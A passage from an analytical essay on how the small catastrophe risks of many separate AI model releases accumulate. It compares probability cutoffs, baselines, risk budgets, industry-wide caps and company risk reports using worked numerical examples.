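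Now suppose each developer has its own method, with its own 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal flaw. A developer's 20 releases together are no more dangerous than one. Each developer can therefore ignore the risk from everything it releases, although the total risk from all five developers is about 1 in 4,000, above the cutoff.

A shared cause can also leave the expected harm unchanged. If a flaw in a common method made each of the 100 releases cause a separate catastrophe, 100 million people would die. The chance of this would be 1 in 20,000, so the expected deaths would again be 5,000. Someone who applied the cutoff to the total probability would ignore all of these expected deaths. Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the possibility that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, judges this risk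 to be low or manageable for now, but expects it to grow as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

### What each repair recommends

The next table shows how many expected deaths count under each rule, assuming the releases are independent and nothing else is likely to kill a million people.

| Rule | One release | One developer's 20 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting, one release at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
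| Tail discounting | 0 | About 900 | About 4,890 |
| Tail discounting of changes, with a new baseline after each release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-policy evaluation, grouped by developer | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Normic cutoff, if every catastrophe would be abnormal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional weighting | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Tail discounting removes the worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities, so it ignores a single release considered alone. But suppose there is already a 1% chance that a pandemic or a war will kill a million people in the same period. The release raises the chance of a million deaths from 1% to about 1.005%, and the rule removes 0.01 percentage points with or without the release. The rule therefore counts nearly all of the release's 50 expected deaths.

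Earlier releases can have the same effect. If the first two could still cause a catastrophe when a developer considers the third, their risks almost fill the part of the ranking that the rule ignores, so the risk from the third counts nearly in full. If the danger from the first two has passed, the developer can ignore the risk from the third as well under the rule.

The version of tail discounting that measures changes from a baseline ignores a single release, however likely other disasters are, because the release makes things worse in only 1 in 20,000 cases. If someone evaluated all 100 releases as one change, the rule would count their combined risk. But if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the rule ignores every one.

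Whole-policy evaluation works here if each developer groups all its own releases, since 1 in 1,000 is ten times the cutoff. But this depends on the number of developers. If 50 developers made two releases each, every developer's total would be just under the cutoff, and only someone who grouped releases across developers would count the risk. Grouping across developers is also needed if each developer's releases share a single cause.

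Under the normic cutoff, whether developers could ignore the risk depends on their evidence. If they had tested their models and safeguards so thoroughly that any catastrophe would need a special explanation, they could ignore the risk from the whole sequence, even after 10,000 releases, when the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%. If they had done little testing and a catastrophe would need no special explanation, they could not ignore the risk from even one release.

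Under proportional weighting, each release counts as 50 expected deaths, and its benefits are worth only 30 lives. The developers should make none of the releases, whether they consider them separately or together. If each release's benefits were worth 80 lives, they should make all 100.

### One person's share of the risk

A regulator who groups all the releases can still divide the risk by person. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people at random from a world population of eight billion. One person's chance of dying because of any of the 100 releases is then about 1 in 200 multiplied by 1 in 8,000, or roughly 6 in 10 million. That is below the lifetime limit of one in a million that US agencies use for many cancer risks. A regulator who applied this limit to each person would ignore the whole sequence, and each person's total risk would not reach the limit until about the 160th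 release.

If we value preventing a death at $6 million, as in the earlier examples, each person's risk is equivalent to a loss of about $3.75, while the benefits, spread evenly, are worth $2.25 per person. The risk therefore outweighs the benefit for everyone, but under the individual cutoff the releases look like a gain of $2.25 each. Across eight billion people, the harm comes to $30 billion and the benefits to $18 billion.

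The result would be different if the danger fell on fewer people. If all the deaths would be in one region with ten million inhabitants, each inhabitant would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying, far above the limit, while the expected number of deaths would still be 5,000. A cutoff for individual risk would then protect the region, although it gives no protection when the same expected number of deaths is spread across the world.

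### Comparing releases with a world without AI

Developers could keep the baseline fixed by comparing every release with the same world without AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the baseline, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that developers must not justify a new model by comparing its marginal risk with that of their previous model. But it says that comparing a new model with others already available has some value.

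*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a fixed baseline. Researchers divide a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into parts. They then use historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement to estimate a value for each part in a world where nobody uses large language models. They repeat the estimates with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. This works less well for loss of control, because that danger has no equivalent in a world without AI.

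A fixed baseline would not be enough in our example, because each release adds an independent risk. A developer who compared a world containing only the latest release with a world without AI would still find an increase of 1 in 20,000 every time. To detect the accumulated risk, the developer has to include all the releases so far. The total is then just below the cutoff after two releases and about 1.5 in 10,000 after the third. Fixed baselines work better for capabilities, because a new model can usually do most of what the old ones could.

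It also matters whether developers express the increase as a difference or as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the difference, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In our example, the second and hundredth releases each add about 50 expected deaths, but the second doubles the total risk and the hundredth raises it by only about 1%. A limit on percentage increases would therefore become easier to meet as the total grew.

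Some recent proposals still compare new models with existing ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models. It acknowledges that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because further training can weaken a downloaded model's safeguards.

Agreeing on a baseline is also difficult. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers need a shared baseline to compare their results but often struggle to establish one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use various baselines. A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate over time, because researchers have to guess what criminals or terrorists could do now if AI had never spread.

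### Budgets for risk

A cap on total risk would limit the sequence directly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests treating a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its models' coding, for example, might assign more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The framework translates the budget into test scores and safeguards. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

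*CENTRY* (2026) also proposes a risk budget, but divides it among the parts of one AI system, such as its data, computing resources and model. It defines risk as expected harm and keeps updating its estimates while the system is in use. This could reveal that a model has become more dangerous since its release, but it would not limit the total risk from 100 separate systems.

A risk budget for each developer has a similar gap. If each of our five developers were allowed a total risk of 1 in 1,000, that would just cover its 20 releases. The developers would all stay within their budgets and still produce a combined risk of about 1 in 200.

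Another proposal, from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), is to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and to specify in advance the safeguards required for each tier. But the boundary between two tiers can act as a new cutoff, like the ferry company's £10 limit on expected loss. If the lowest tier covered anything below 100 expected deaths, each of our releases would fall into it, although their combined total would be 5,000 expected deaths.

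A regulator could instead cap the rate at which risk increases. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole industry would allow two of these releases a year rather than ten. After 50 years, however, the developers would have made all 100 releases and run the same total risk. The cap gives people more time to notice problems and develop safeguards, but it reduces the total risk only if later releases become safer.

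### Sharing one limit among developers

Banking regulation offers a possible model for a limit that covers a whole industry. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and regulators also watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator for the AI industry and safety requirements that depend on each model's risk profile. One of its measures is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

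ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* measures the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, and *R* measures its reach relative to the most widely deployed model. Both range from 0 to 1. The coordinator would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. It would also set a minimum value of *R* for highly capable models, so that a powerful model in a closed test environment would not count as harmless.

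This scale moves with the industry, which is a disadvantage for capping total risk, though the paper considers it an advantage. If every model's reach doubled, *R* would stay the same for all of them. If only the most widely deployed model's reach doubled, every other model's *R* would halve, unless it was already at the minimum, even though those models were as dangerous as before. To limit the total, a coordinator would need a fixed scale and would have to add up the risks from all the models.

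Someone would then have to divide the limit among the developers. Suppose the industry may run a total risk of 1 in 1,000, which is enough for 20 of our releases. Equal shares would give each of the five developers four releases. A sixth developer could enter only if the others gave up some of theirs, and a company could gain a larger share by splitting in two. If the limit were allotted first come, first served, developers would have a reason to hurry, and at ten releases a year they would use it up in two years. An auction would give the shares to the releases that companies expected to be most profitable, which might not do the most good.

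Without fixed shares, developers might use each other's plans as an excuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether a company should account for the risk it expects from competitors' future systems, and warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must provide a risk analysis, and judge whether each analysis is adequate. It also recommends that countries harmonise their rules. This would give somebody responsibility for the whole industry, but the recommended standard does not limit total risk. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer would need a strong argument that its models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If "significantly" meant "by more than 1 in 10,000", each of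 our 100 releases could meet such a standard.

### Regular reports on everything a company has deployed

Companies can assess several releases together without waiting for a regulator, as Anthropic does in its regular risk reports. In each report, the company must assess the overall level of risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and review how safeguards have changed since the previous report. This is closer to proportional weighting than to a cutoff, because the company has to weigh the combined risk even if it is small.

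If one of our developers kept all 20 models available, such a report would cover a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the developer instead withdrew its old models and offered only the two newest, a report on the available models would cover a risk just under 1 in 10,000. Ten yearly reports could each describe a negligible risk, although the developer's models would together have carried about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over the decade. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep a running total that included withdrawn models and planned releases.

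Even if each developer reported its risk completely, somebody else would have to combine the five totals and would need to know whether the risks shared a cause. Five risks of 1 in 1,000 would total about 1 in 200 if they were independent, but only 1 in 1,000 if one flaw would affect all five companies at once.

Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, since the company judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases.

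### Weak estimates

All these limits require estimates of very small probabilities, and experience with earlier releases helps little. If each release had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 releases would still have about a 5% chance of passing without one. A perfect record over 100 releases is therefore only weak evidence against a risk 600 times as high as the one in our example. To rule out a risk above 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence, we would need about 60,000 equally dangerous releases without a catastrophe.

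Developers can get better evidence by testing capabilities and safeguards, but they still have to turn the results into a probability. The total risk for 100 releases would be about 4.9% if the true risk per release were ten times our estimate, and about 0.05% if it were a tenth of the estimate. Both totals are above the cutoff, so even a rough estimate can show that the sequence needs attention. A precise budget is harder to enforce, because a tenfold error could change the number of releases allowed from two to 20.

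Companies have also said little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. It also found that only Meta had committed to look for new kinds of risk after deployment and include them in its risk models. A company's estimate of total risk may therefore be too low if it covers only the dangers on its original list.

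### Benefits that accumulate too

A cap on risk can prevent valuable releases. If each of our releases saved 80 lives, its expected net gain would be 30 lives. An industry-wide cap of 1 in 10,000 would allow only two releases and block the other 98, for an expected net loss of 2,940 lives.

Comparing the total benefits with the total risk can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the first 40 releases would save 80 lives each, and the remaining 60 would save only 20 each because the most useful applications already existed. All 100 together would save 4,400 lives, fewer than the 5,000 expected deaths, so a regulator who could only accept or reject the whole sequence should reject it. But the number of lives saved by the first 40 releases would exceed their expected deaths by 1,200, so a regulator who could stop the sequence at any point should allow only those 40.
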